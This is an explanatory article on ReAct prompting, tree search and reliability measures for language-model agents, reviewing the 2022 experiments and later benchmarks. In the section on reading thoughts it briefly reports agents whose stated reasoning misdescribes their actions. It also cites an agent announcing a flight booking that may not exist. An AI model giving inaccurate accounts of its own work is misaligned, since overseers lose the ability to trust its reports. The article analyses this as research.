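# ReAct prompting and tree search as ways to make language-model agents more reliable

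## Language-model agents, chains of thought and reliability

A language-model agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model writes an action, such as a web search or a command, and a surrounding program carries it out. The program then adds the result to the text the model uses to write its next action. These agents rebook flights, repair software and look things up, but the same agent can complete a task the first time and fail at it the second.

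Two early methods try to improve the results of language-model agents mainly through prompting. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) has the model alternate written thoughts with actions and read the result of each action before continuing. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) replaces the single line of work with a search over partial solutions. The model proposes and scores these itself, so it can drop a weak one and return to an earlier point. It is not clear that either method makes an agent dependable rather than just better on average, and judging this requires defining some terms.

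### Prompts and chains of thought

A language model takes some text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. After "The capital of France is", nearly all the probability falls on "Paris". To produce a longer text, the program picks a token, appends it and repeats. It can pick the most likely token every time (greedy decoding), but more often it picks at random according to the probabilities, which is one reason the same input can produce different texts. This procedure never erases a token. The model can write a correction later, but the mistake stays in the text that all later tokens depend on.

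The prompt is the text the model starts from, such as "Translate into French: cheese". An exemplar is a worked example in the prompt for the model to imitate, such as "dog: chien" before "cheese:".

A chain of thought is step-by-step reasoning that the model writes before its answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, elicited it by changing only the examples in the prompt. In their best-known illustration, the model has to work out how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more. When the example in the prompt, a similar problem about tennis balls, gave only the answer, the model answered 27. When the example included the arithmetic, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. The 3 was already in the text when the model added the 6, and a problem with more steps gets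 more tokens and therefore more computation.

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes chain-of-thought prompting as standard, and developers now also sell models with reasoning built in. The chain gives a reader some idea of how the model might have reached its answer, though the stated reasoning may not match the process that produced the answer.

A single sampled chain may reach a wrong answer by chance. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) proposed self-consistency, which means sampling several chains and taking the most common final answer. If five chains on the apple problem end in 9, 9, 27, 9 and 3, the answer is 9. The hope is that correct chains, even when their steps differ, agree on the final answer more often than faulty ones do.

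Voting makes the model's most likely answer even more likely to be chosen, whether or not it is right. If five independent chains answer a yes-or-no question and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 68% of the time. That falls to about 32% if each chain is right only 40% of the time. Voting also requires answers that can match, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. Two essays or two long sequences of actions almost never do.

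### The agent loop

A chain of thought draws only on the prompt and on what the model learned in training. If it contains a misremembered date, the error carries into every later step. An agent can use tools to check the date. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language-model tools, defines an agent as "something that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", which is a nearly complete definition.

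Suppose a customer asks a shop's agent to return a water bottle. The model first writes a thought, which is text addressed to itself, noting that it needs the order and its status. It then writes an action, a call to the shop's order database, which the surrounding program executes. The database returns an observation that the order exists and has arrived. In its next thought, the model notes that the shop accepts returns of delivered goods once the customer confirms. Its next action is a message asking for confirmation, and the customer's reply is another observation. The agent files the return only after the customer confirms. The full sequence of thoughts, actions and observations in one attempt is its trajectory.

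At step t, the agent chooses an action a_t based on its context, c_t = (o_1, a_1, …, a_(t−1), o_t), the record of all observations and actions so far. ReAct's only formal addition is to allow thoughts, which are actions with no effect outside the model. A thought returns no observation and only lengthens the context, but the longer context may make the right next action easier to produce.

A chain of thought lacks observations. Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents* calls it crucial that an agent get "ground truth" from its environment at each step, and warns of compounding errors. Observations can help keep errors from compounding, but only if they expose the error and the agent then acts on it. A database that responds "payment not found" exposes the error without any extra check, while one that accepts a return for the wrong item leaves the error hidden.

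### Searching a tree

An agent can recover from a bad step by acting on feedback. It can also do so by considering several possible steps and keeping the good ones. This idea goes back to the 1950s, when Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon treated problem solving as a search through a tree. Each node is a partial solution, and each branch down from it is a step that extends that solution.

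A small puzzle shows the parts. The solver must get from 2 to 10 in exactly two moves, each of which either doubles the number or adds 3.

```
2
├── double → 4
│   ├── double → 8
│   └── add 3  → 7
└── add 3  → 5
    ├── double → 10   (target)
    └── add 3  → 8
```

Breadth-first search works through the tree level by level, visiting 2, then 4 and 5, then 8, 7 and 10. Depth-first search follows one branch to its end, then backtracks, or returns to an earlier node, to try another. It goes from 2 to 4 to 8, finds that 8 is wrong, backtracks to 4 and tries 7, then backtracks to 2 before going on to 5 and 10.

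Pruning means discarding a node without exploring what lies beneath it. A solver who notices that the largest number reachable from 4 in one move is 8 can prune the upper half of the tree. If a solver can only write forward, it cannot recover from choosing to double first.

Large trees need pruning. With five options at each of 20 steps, there are about 95 trillion complete paths, so a practical search keeps a handful of nodes at each level and drops the rest. Arithmetic proves that the cut is justified in the puzzle, but most tasks allow no such proof, so a state evaluator has to estimate how promising each partial solution is. In Tree of Thoughts, the evaluator is the same language model under a different prompt. If it wrongly scores the 5 as hopeless, the search drops the only route to the answer and cannot recover it by searching further.

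If reasoning is viewed as a tree, a chain of thought is one path from top to bottom. Self-consistency generates several complete paths and compares only their final answers.

Backtracking in the puzzle also leaves nothing to undo, because returning to 2 only means looking at it again, but an agent acts on things outside itself. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that one can reset a test database, "but a sent message stays sent". Tree search suits an agent best when the agent can undo or simulate its actions.

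### Why long tasks fail

An agent that performs well on each step can still fail at a long task most of the time. For example, if an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, the steps are independent, and the agent cannot repair errors, its chance of completing a 20-step task without a mistake is 0.95^20, or about 36%.

The same formula can be rearranged to give the length of task an agent can manage. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) shows that if each step succeeds with probability p, overall success falls to a level s after roughly ln(s)/ln(p) steps. An agent with p = 0.95 therefore has even odds of completing a task of about 14 steps, and one with p = 0.99 has even odds at about 69. Those four percentage points of step accuracy might look like a minor gain on a test of short questions, but they make the feasible task five times as long.

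Real agents break both assumptions. Errors already in the context can make further errors more likely, which lowers the success rate below what the formula predicts, while agents that notice and correct their mistakes do better than predicted. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of work on long tasks, therefore treats independent compounding as a useful null model rather than a confirmed law. The 36% is best read as a baseline for identifying where there is room for improvement.

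One response is to raise p by building a better model. ReAct and Tree of Thoughts keep the same model and relax the other assumptions in the calculation, that errors cannot be corrected and that the agent has only one candidate for each step.

If half of all errors show up in the next observation and the agent corrects each of these at once, the rate of lasting errors falls from 5% to 2.5% per step, and success over 20 steps rises from 36% to about 60%. Wang, Wen and colleagues work through a model in which an error contaminates the run without ending it immediately. In each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing for good. With no recovery, about one run in ten survives 100 steps. If a contaminated run has a 25% chance per step of becoming clean again, about six in ten survive. These numbers are chosen, not measured, but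 they show how much a modest ability to correct errors, which ReAct is meant to enable, can improve reliability over a long run.

Suppose instead that the agent drafts two independent candidates for every step and always picks a correct one if there is one. Both candidates are wrong only 0.25% of the time, so success over 20 steps is about 95%. Comparing this with 60% overstates the benefit of tree search, because the calculation assumes a perfect judge. If the judge picks at random, each step is right 95% of the time and success over 20 steps is back to 36%, even though the agent has drafted twice as many candidates. The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because two candidates from the same model may rest on the same misconception, in which case the second adds little.

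An agent therefore needs observations that reveal its errors before it can correct them, and tree search needs an evaluator that can distinguish good candidates from bad ones. A task may provide only one of these.

### Reliability and average success

Two agents that each succeed in 70% of their attempts over a set of ten tasks can differ in how predictable their failures are. One might complete the same seven tasks every time and fail the same three, while another has a 70% chance of completing each task. A user can learn which tasks not to give the first agent, but the second is equally likely to fail at any of them.

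Average success is the share of attempts that succeed. Reliability is about whether a user can count on the next attempt. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrow from aviation and nuclear engineering to divide it into four properties:

- consistency, or behaving the same way on repeated runs
- robustness to changed conditions, such as a reworded request or a tool that times out
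- predictability, meaning that the agent's stated confidence tracks its actual chance of success
- safety, in the narrow sense that failures do limited damage

They score the consistency of outcomes on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate on that task. The first agent scores 1 on every task and the second scores 0.16. An agent that always failed would also score 1, so consistency is valuable only when the agent also succeeds.

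Two further measures combine the two. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds; Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, used it for programs that a computer could test automatically. pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all k attempts succeed; Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, a test of customer-service agents, proposed it for work in which people expect the same good result every time. For independent attempts at one task with success rate p:

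pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

An agent that succeeds at a task 70% of the time has about a 99.8% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts (pass@5 = 1 − 0.3^5), but only about a 16.8% chance of succeeding in all five (pass^5 = 0.7^5). To have a 95% chance of succeeding five times in a row, it would need a success rate of about 99% on each attempt.

For a set of tasks, researchers calculate the measure for each task and then average the results. Averaging p across tasks first would hide the difference between the two imaginary agents. The agent with seven dependable tasks has a pass@5 and a pass^5 of exactly 70%, while the other has a pass@5 of 99.8% and a pass^5 of 16.8%. Because p is unknown in practice, researchers run each task more than k times. They estimate pass^k as the share of all possible groups of k recorded attempts that contain only successes, and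 pass@k as the share that contain at least one.

A high pass@k can make an agent seem more reliable than it is in practice. Chen, Tworek and colleagues note that it equals the result of making k attempts and having an oracle that already knows the tests pick the best. A programmer with a good set of tests has a fair substitute for the oracle, but a customer with five conflicting answers about a refund does not. If a single attempt is right 70% of the time, choosing among the five at random is also right 70% of the time. The agent's own report is a poor guide too. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that ends by announcing a flight booking, when success depends on whether the reservation exists in the database. Repeated attempts can also do harm, since five tries at booking a flight may leave the passenger with five tickets.

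## The original ReAct experiments

The first ReAct experiments measured average success, not reliability. In October 2022, Yao and colleagues at Princeton University and Google tested the method on two question-answering tasks, a household game and a simulated online shop. They used PaLM-540B, a Google language model that is weak by today's standards, and in the main experiments they changed only its prompt. Adding thoughts to actions improved results on all four tasks, but on one of the question-answering tasks the model did better without tools.

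### Thoughts as a kind of action

Let A be the set of actions that an environment accepts, such as a search or a click, and let L be the set of all possible text. A ReAct agent chooses its next move from the larger set A ∪ L. When it picks an action a_t from A, the environment returns an observation and the context grows by both:

c_(t+1) = (c_t, a_t, o_(t+1))

When it picks a thought â_t from L, there is no observation, and the context grows by the thought alone:

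c_(t+1) = (c_t, â_t)

A thought therefore adds no new information about the world, but the model can use it to split the goal into parts, pick out the relevant line of an observation, recall a commonsense fact, track its progress, or change the plan after something goes wrong.

The space of possible thoughts, L, is practically unlimited, so learning from scratch which thoughts are useful would be very hard. Yao and colleagues instead rely on what a large language model has already learned about plausible text, plus one to six exemplars. To make an exemplar, a person solves a task and types out their thoughts alongside their actions.

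The exemplars also show the model how often to write a thought. Those for question answering have dense thoughts, one before every action. The game and the shop can take dozens of actions, many of them obvious, so their exemplars have sparse thoughts at a few important points and leave the timing to the model. In the game, a thought is a command that starts with "think:", and the program returns "OK."

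The prompts for the rival methods came from the same exemplars. Deleting the thoughts gives an action-only prompt. Deleting the actions and observations gives a chain-of-thought prompt, and deleting all three leaves bare questions and answers. This makes the comparisons fairly clean, because every method gets the same solved tasks to imitate. (The sample action-only prompt for the game in the paper's appendix still has one thought in it, apparently by oversight. If anything, that would help the baseline.)

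### Looking things up on Wikipedia

HotpotQA is a set of questions whose answers require facts from two or more Wikipedia passages. FEVER is a set of claims, and the task is to decide whether Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or contains too little information to tell. In both cases the model received only the question or claim, without the relevant passages.

The agent had three actions. search[entity] returned the first five sentences of the Wikipedia page with that name or, if there was no such page, the names of five similar ones. lookup[string] returned the next sentence on the page that contained the string, like the "find" command in a browser. finish[answer] submitted an answer. These tools were deliberately much weaker than an ordinary search engine, so that the agent had to reason about which page to open.

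One of the six HotpotQA exemplars uses all three actions. A person wrote it, so it shows what the agent should do, not what it did. The question asks for the elevation range of the area that the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny, an episode of mountain building, extends into. The annotator's first thought is to search for the orogeny, find the area, and then find its elevation. search[Colorado orogeny] returns an introduction that does not mention an eastern sector. The annotator notes this in the next thought, and lookup[eastern sector] finds a sentence about the High Plains. search[High Plains] then returns only a notice that the name refers to two different regions. The annotator chooses one in another thought, and search[High Plains (United States)] gives a range from around 1,800 to 7,000 feet. The annotator concludes in the last thought that this is the answer and submits it with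 finish[1,800 to 7,000 ft].

Two of the five thoughts deal with a search that did not return what the annotator wanted. The chain-of-thought version of this exemplar just states that the eastern sector extends into the High Plains and gives their elevation, so a model that imitates it has to remember both facts correctly.

### ReAct against chain of thought

HotpotQA scores are exact match, the percentage of answers with the same wording as the reference answer. FEVER scores are the percentage of correct verdicts. All results below are for PaLM-540B.

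| Method | HotpotQA | FEVER |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Chain of thought | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Self-consistency (21 chains) | 33.4 | 60.4 |
| Actions only | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| Self-consistency, falling back on ReAct | 34.2 | 64.6 |
| ReAct, falling back on self-consistency | 35.1 | 62.0 |

ReAct beat the action-only agent by about two points on each task. It scored 4.6 points higher than chain of thought on FEVER but 2.0 points lower on HotpotQA. On HotpotQA it also scored slightly lower than the same model answering directly, even though ReAct let the model consult Wikipedia and reason about what it read.

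The small gap between ReAct and chain of thought on HotpotQA may not mean much. When Yao and colleagues ran ReAct on a random subset of 500 questions, it scored 29.4, the same as chain of thought in the main comparison. ReAct alone therefore seems to have given no advantage on HotpotQA. On FEVER, it scored only half a point above self-consistency, which uses no tools. Specialised systems did far better on both tasks, scoring 67.5 on HotpotQA after training on roughly 140,000 examples and 89.5 on FEVER after training on roughly 90,000.

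FEVER probably suits ReAct better because a false claim may differ from a true one by a single detail. One claim is that *Reign Over Me* is an American film made in 2010. The ReAct agent searched for the film, noted that it dates from 2007 and refuted the claim. With chain-of-thought prompting, the model wrongly confirmed the 2010 date. The action-only agent ran the same search but still judged the claim true. Here the agent needed the observation to get the date and the thought to compare it with the claim.

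### How the two methods failed

To find out why ReAct did not win on HotpotQA, Yao and colleagues sampled 50 correct and 50 incorrect trajectories from each method, 200 in all, and labelled them by hand. Among the failures, the causes were very different:

| Cause of failure | ReAct | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning error | 47% | 16% |
| Useless search result | 23% | – |
| Hallucinated facts or reasoning | 0% | 56% |
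| Right answer, different wording | 29% | 28% |

The main problem with chain of thought was hallucination, meaning that the model made something up. For example, when asked what year a journal from an organisation in the Bronx was first published, the model answered 1916 with no support, while the reference answer is 1909. ReAct had no such failures in the sample, which is the paper's best evidence that observations keep an agent's answers based on facts.

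However, the ReAct agent reasoned worse than chain of thought. One of its errors, which chain of thought did not make, was to get stuck repeating its previous thoughts and actions. Yao and colleagues suspect that this is partly due to greedy decoding, in which the program always picks the most likely next token. If the context already contains the same thought and action twice, a third copy may well be the most likely continuation. They suggest that beam search might help. It keeps several candidate texts at once, which is a small step towards tree search.

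Useless search results caused another 23% of ReAct's failures. A search for "goddess frigg", for instance, finds no page because the page is called "Frigg". An agent can recover from an uninformative result, but Yao and colleagues found that such results often disrupted the reasoning that followed.

More than a quarter of the answers marked wrong under each method were correct but worded differently from the reference answer. For example, the model answered "Psych" to a question about a television series, and the reference answer was "Psych is an American detective comedy-drama". If the sample is representative, counting such answers as correct would raise both methods to about the same score, just under 50%. Some reference answers were also out of date. In one example about the size of a hotel, only ReAct found the current figure, which doesn't count as correct under exact match.

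In the study's samples of 50 correct answers per method, the reasoning or facts were wrong in 3 of ReAct's (6%) and 7 of chain of thought's (14%). Yao and colleagues treat this as a further sign that ReAct is more trustworthy, but a difference this small could easily be chance. ReAct can still hallucinate, as one of its three cases shows. Asked which of two board games, *San Marco* and *About Time*, came out first, the agent found a district of Venice instead of the first game and nothing for the second. It then asserted that *About Time* is a 2013 film and correctly concluded that *San Marco* came first.

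### Combining ReAct with self-consistency

ReAct can also fail by not using the model's own knowledge. Given the claim that Soyuz was part of the American space program, the ReAct agent ran two searches, found no page that mentioned both, and answered that there was not enough information. With chain-of-thought prompting, the model correctly stated that Soyuz is a Russian spacecraft but still reached the wrong verdict. An agent that combined search results with the model's own knowledge should do better than one that relied on either alone.

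Yao and colleagues built two such combinations. In the first, the agent starts with ReAct and switches to self-consistency if it has not answered within seven steps on HotpotQA or five on FEVER. Allowing more steps would hardly have helped, since fewer than 2% of the trajectories that reached a correct answer needed that many. In the second, the model first samples chains of thought and switches to ReAct if no answer gets at least half the votes.

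Both combinations beat self-consistency on both tasks. Starting with ReAct worked best on HotpotQA (35.1), and starting with self-consistency worked best on FEVER (64.6). The combinations needed only three to five sampled chains to match self-consistency with 21.

ReAct accounts for only part of the gain on HotpotQA. The summary that Yao and colleagues posted on Google's research blog compares the combined method's score of 35.1 with 29.4 for a single chain of thought, a gain of 5.7 points, but omits the score for self-consistency alone. That score is 33.4, so self-consistency accounts for 4.0 of those points and ReAct for 1.7. On FEVER the two contribute about equally, with self-consistency adding 4.1 points to chain of thought and ReAct adding another 4.2.

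The switching rules may matter more for reliability than the scores do, because a missing answer and a split vote are signs of trouble that the program can detect without knowing the right answer. The rules still miss some errors, since an agent can finish promptly with a wrong answer and 21 chains can produce the same wrong answer.

### Teaching smaller models to use ReAct

Smaller models had difficulty imitating ReAct from a few examples. With PaLM-8B and PaLM-62B, ReAct prompting gave the worst HotpotQA results of the four basic methods (direct answers, chain of thought, actions only and ReAct). The model has to learn both how to reason and how to use the tools from six examples.

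Yao and colleagues then fine-tuned these small models on ReAct trajectories. They had PaLM-540B produce the trajectories, kept 3,000 that ended in a correct answer, and trained the small models further to reproduce them in full. After fine-tuning, ReAct went from the worst method on these models to the best. The fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model beat every prompting method on the 62-billion-parameter model, and the fine-tuned 62-billion-parameter model beat every prompting method on PaLM-540B.

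Fine-tuning on direct answers or chains of thought helped much less. Yao and colleagues argue that those examples teach a model to memorise facts, some of them false, while ReAct trajectories teach it to look facts up, a skill that carries over to new questions. The result suggests that small ReAct agents were weak because of the prompting, not the format. Later work has taken training much further by using reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from the success or failure of its own attempts.

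### Household chores in a text game

ALFWorld is a text game set in a simulated house. The agent gets a goal, such as putting a clean knife on a countertop, and types commands like "go to cabinet 1" or "take knife 1 from countertop 2". The game has six types of task. A house can have more than 50 locations, and even an expert may need more than 50 steps to finish a task.

For each type of task, Yao and colleagues annotated three trajectories and put two of them in the prompt. Three trajectories make six ordered pairs, so they had six versions of the prompt, and they tested each on the same 134 games. The agent solved 71% of the games with the best ReAct prompt, 57% on average across the six, and 48% with the worst. It solved 45% with the best action-only prompt.

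The knife game shows how a thought can help. The action-only agent picked up the knife and tried to clean it without walking to the sink. The game replied "Nothing happens," and the agent then kept repeating the same few commands. After picking up the knife, the ReAct agent wrote that it next needed to go to the sink and clean it, and then did so. The thought added no new information, but it put the next subgoal directly before the next command.

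ReAct's success rate varied by 23 points across six prompts that differed only in which two exemplars they contained and in what order. Yao and colleagues describe ReAct as robust to the choice of prompt, and its worst prompt did beat the best action-only one, but the spread is a poor result by the definition of robustness that Rabanser and colleagues use. The widely quoted 71% is the best of the six scores, chosen on the same games used to measure it. Someone who wrote a single prompt should have expected a success rate closer to 57%.

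The paper's headline comparison is with BUTLER, an agent that learned from 100,000 expert trajectories for each type of task and solved 37% of the games at best. ReAct beat it by 34 points with only two examples, which is impressive. The lead would have been smaller against a GPT-2 model that Vincent Micheli and François Fleuret had fine-tuned on 3,553 tasks, which did much better than BUTLER. Yao and colleagues leave that model out of the comparison because it trained on all six types of task together. The comparison with the action-only agent is more informative because that agent differs from ReAct only in lacking the thoughts.

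To test whether any thoughts would have helped, Yao and colleagues imitated Inner Monologue, an earlier method for robots in which the text between actions only describes the state of the environment and what remains to be done. They rewrote the exemplars with frequent thoughts that named the goal and the current subgoal, but did not say when a subgoal was complete, what came next or where an object was likely to be. With these prompts, the agent solved 53% of games at best and 48% on average, compared with 71% and 57% with ReAct.

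In the knife game, the Inner Monologue version repeatedly wrote that it needed to find a clean knife, took a dirty one and put it on the countertop as if the job were done. Yao and colleagues conclude that the content of thoughts matters, particularly planning and common sense, though later experiments on the same game challenge this explanation. In their own results, however, the Inner Monologue style did better than ReAct on cleaning tasks as a whole, with 68% against 58%.

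### Shopping online

WebShop is a simulated shop with 1.18 million real products from Amazon. The agent reads an instruction, such as a request for a nightstand with drawers and a nickel finish for under $140, then searches, clicks and buys. A purchase counts as a success only if it meets every requirement. Yao and colleagues gave the agent one example and tested it on 500 instructions.

On WebShop, an online shopping benchmark, ReAct succeeded on 40.0% of tasks and the action-only agent on 30.1%. An agent trained on 1,012 human trajectories succeeded on 29.1%, and further training by reinforcement learning did not improve that rate. Human experts reached 59.6%, largely because they looked at more products and reworded their searches more often.

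ReAct's lead was smaller, 66.6 to 62.3, on a second measure that gives partial credit for each requirement met. The thoughts seem to have mostly helped the agent get the last details right. One customer wanted a sixteen-pack of apple cinnamon freeze-dried banana chips for under $50. The action-only agent opened the first search result, a strawberry banana product in a pack of 100 for $85, and bought it. The ReAct agent wrote down why the first two results did not fit, opened the third, chose the right flavour and pack size, and got full marks.

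It is less clear than the paper suggests whether these gains carried over to other models. In an appendix, Yao and colleagues report that GPT-3, an OpenAI model, did better than PaLM-540B with ReAct prompts on HotpotQA and ALFWorld, where it solved 78.4% of the games. GPT-3 did worse on the other two tasks, which are reported on their code page, *ReAct Prompting*. It scored 54% on a sample of FEVER claims, against 62.2% for PaLM-540B, and 35.8% on WebShop, against 40% for PaLM-540B. Neither source includes results for an action-only agent built on GPT-3, so the results show that ReAct prompts work on a second model but not that the thoughts helped.

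### Reading and editing the thoughts

Yao and colleagues also claim that ReAct makes agents easier to understand and control. Someone reading a trajectory can tell which facts came from the environment and which from the model, and follow the basis for each decision. A person can also correct an agent by editing its thoughts, which is much less work than typing dozens of actions.

The ReAct paper demonstrates human correction with a game of ALFWorld that the agent was losing because of a hallucinated thought. After a person deleted the false sentence and added some hints to a later thought, the agent finished the task. An action-only agent has no thoughts to edit, and changing a few of its actions may not change the rest of its behaviour. The game also shows that ReAct does sometimes fail by hallucinating, although none of the sampled HotpotQA failures had that cause.

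This single example shows that thoughts can affect later actions, but Yao and colleagues leave a systematic study to future work. The hints came from someone who could see what had gone wrong, so the example is weak evidence of how often a user would notice in time.

Even unedited thoughts can be an inaccurate account of what the agent does, as two of the paper's successful examples show. Before buying the banana chips, the ReAct agent wrote that the item was available in a pack of 6 and seemed good to buy, but then it clicked on the pack of 16. In the knife game, it wrote that it would check the possible locations one by one, but it walked past three closed cabinets and three closed drawers without opening any of them, then found the knife on a countertop.

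### The same benchmarks in 2026

Scores on all four tasks depend heavily on the set-up, so comparisons within one experiment are safer than comparisons across years. *Track, Rank, Crack* (Liu, 2026) tested ReAct on HotpotQA with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and reported an exact-match score of 60.2, more than twice PaLM's. The task was easier, because the agent searched ten supplied paragraphs instead of the whole of Wikipedia. Asking for explicit step-by-step reasoning before each action lowered the score to 57.7. Liu's method, in which the agent keeps organised notes of confirmed facts, hypotheses and open questions, reached 66.1. This suggests that how an agent organises its reasoning can still matter, even where more reasoning does not help.

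In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) ask whether letting an agent choose its own searches justifies the extra model calls. They gave a 9-billion-parameter model 293 claims to check from FEVER and two related datasets. With small collections of evidence, agents and other multi-step methods used two to nine times as many model calls as a single-search system and were not consistently more accurate. On these small collections, the single-search system wrongly answered "not enough information" on 34 claims, but in 33 of those cases the model already had the complete evidence, so more searching could not fix the error. With the full collections, evidence was harder to find and accuracy fell, and the agent did not make up the loss.

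On the two interactive tasks, the advantage of thoughts over actions alone has nearly disappeared for some newer models. In *Unified Context Evolution for LLM Agents*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4.1-mini solved 75.4% of ALFWorld games with ReAct and 73.1% without thoughts, a difference of three games out of 134. In *SGG-ReflAct*, Jung and Jung (2026) report a gap of the same size for GPT-4o, at 80.6% against 78.4%. On WebShop, Zhu and colleagues' results reversed the 2022 finding, at 30.0% with ReAct and 37.0% without thoughts. They used only 100 tasks, so the reversal may be chance, but the original ten-point gain did not reappear. Perhaps these models can keep track of a simple task without written thoughts.

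Newer models do not always score higher. In *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths* (2026), ReAct with GPT-5.4-mini solved 38.8% of ALFWorld games on the first try, below PaLM's average. It solved 96% of the simplest tasks and none of the cleaning tasks. Such an uneven result probably has more to do with the prompt or the rules of the set-up than with the model's ability.

Training has made far more difference than prompting. Du, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth Before Breadth*, used reinforcement learning to bring Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to 96.1% on ALFWorld and 82.6% on WebShop. They cite 31.2% and 19.5% for the same model with ReAct prompting. With prompting alone, the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 60.3% and 35.9%.

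ALFWorld may also be a poorer test of reasoning than it looked in 2022. *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026) describes a script that solves all 134 games without a language model. The script visits places in a fixed order, based on where each kind of object usually was in the training games, and checks only whether the object is there. Once it has the object, it follows a set sequence of steps for that type of task. The strongest trained agent tested still solved about 75% of the games with every observation blanked out, because its list of permitted actions revealed where things were.

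PaLM's prompts had no such list, so that shortcut does not explain the ReAct results, but the script might. The script consists of an order in which to search and a sequence of steps to follow, and the thoughts in the ReAct exemplars spell out both: lettuce is likely to be in the fridge or on the dining table, and after finding it the agent must take it, clean it and put it down. ReAct's large gain on ALFWorld may therefore have come from thoughts keeping a forgetful model on a good routine, rather than helping it respond to what it saw.

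## Which parts of ReAct matter in a household game

In their ALFWorld experiments, Yao and colleagues varied the thoughts but always used prompt examples from the same type of task as the test game. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, separately varied where the thoughts appear, what they contain and how closely the examples match the task.

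They conclude that neither the position nor the content of the thoughts explains the agent's success, and that the model mostly copies exemplars that resemble the task. They seem to be right about position, at least in ALFWorld. The results on content differ between models, and the main test of whether resemblance matters also removed information that the agent needed.

The experiments tested GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Instruct and GPT-4 from OpenAI, and Claude 3 Opus from Anthropic. The two GPT-3.5 models played the usual 134 games. Because of cost, GPT-4 and Claude Opus played only 60, ten of each type. *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025), a later extended version by the same team, adds an agent without thoughts, a slightly later version of GPT-4 and the WebShop shopping task.

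### Three groups of changes

Only the exemplars change, not the test games. The models imitate the exemplars, so changing the thoughts in them also changes the thoughts the models write during the game.

One group of changes concerns the position of the thoughts. In an ordinary ReAct exemplar, the agent finds an apple and then writes that it needs to put the apple on the side table. Verma and colleagues merged all such thoughts into one long thought at the start, reworded as a plan: once I find an apple, next I need to take it. A second version also removes the names, so the plan refers only to "the object" and "the desired location".

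Another group of variants changes the content of the thoughts. The placebo version replaces each thought with "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", which contains nothing about the task. Another reverses the order of the sentences. Two more add failed actions to the exemplars, such as putting down an apple that the agent has not picked up, followed by the game's reply, "Nothing happens". One of these two includes thoughts that explain the failures.

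The remaining changes make the exemplars less like the test game. They include using synonyms for objects and places, changing the goal location and adding pointless steps, and showing only the shortest solution. The most drastic change is taking one or both exemplars from another type of task.

The table gives the percentage of games solved. The score for GPT-3.5-Instruct with the original prompt is from the 2025 version of the study; the 2024 version gives 44.7.

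| Exemplars | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ReAct | 27.6 | 50.7 | 23.3 | 56.6 |
| All thoughts at the front | 46.6 | 61.9 | 43.3 | 50.0 |
| The same, without names | 41.0 | 50.7 | 33.3 | 46.6 |
| Placebo thoughts | 30.0 | 41.0 | 36.6 | 30.0 |
| Sentences reversed | 28.3 | 42.5 | 30.0 | 50.0 |
| Failed actions | 43.3 | 47.0 | 50.0 | 53.3 |
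| Failed actions, explained | 41.6 | 44.7 | 36.6 | 30.0 |
| Synonyms | 1.6 | 47.6 | 13.3 | 50.0 |
| New goal location, pointless steps | 30.0 | 42.5 | 23.3 | 46.6 |
| Shortest solution | 20.1 | 39.5 | 50.0 | 43.3 |
| One exemplar of each type | 32.0 | too long | 23.3 | 50.0 |
| One of two from another type | 28.3 | 17.9 | 16.6 | 60.0 |
| Both from another type | 1.6 | 5.2 | 0.0 | 6.6 |

A score near 50% has a margin of error of roughly 13 percentage points either way with 60 games, and about 8 points with 134. Bhambri and colleagues report confidence intervals that fit a sample of 100 games for every model, so the intervals are too narrow for GPT-4 and Claude Opus, which were tested on fewer than 100.

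### Thoughts at the front

Moving the thoughts to the front raised the success rate of GPT-3.5-Turbo from 27.6% to 46.6% and that of GPT-4 from 23.3% to 43.3%. Gains this large are unlikely to be chance, even for GPT-4, which went from 14 games won to 26. Claude Opus fell from 56.6% to 50%, a difference of only four games.

Thoughts in the middle of a task can do harm, as in one sample game where the agent had to put a pencil on a shelf. The ReAct agent found the pencil and reached the first shelf, then wrote that the shelf was empty, so it needed to find another. It rejected the second shelf because it already had a mug on it. After more thoughts like these, the agent wrote that it couldn't put the pencil anywhere in the room, and it lost the game. The agent succeeded when it instead made a single plan at the start.

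Some of the gain may come from a better plan rather than from the position of the thought. In the sample prompts in the paper's appendix, the merged thought states the whole goal, which is to find an apple, take it and put it on the side table, while the thoughts in the basic ReAct prompt do not.

In *ReflAct*, Kim, Rhee and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison on four other models and also found no need to interleave reasoning and acting in ALFWorld. Their agent that planned once and then only acted did as well as ReAct or slightly better. With GPT-4o it scored 85.8% against ReAct's 85.1%, and with Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, both methods scored 81.3%.

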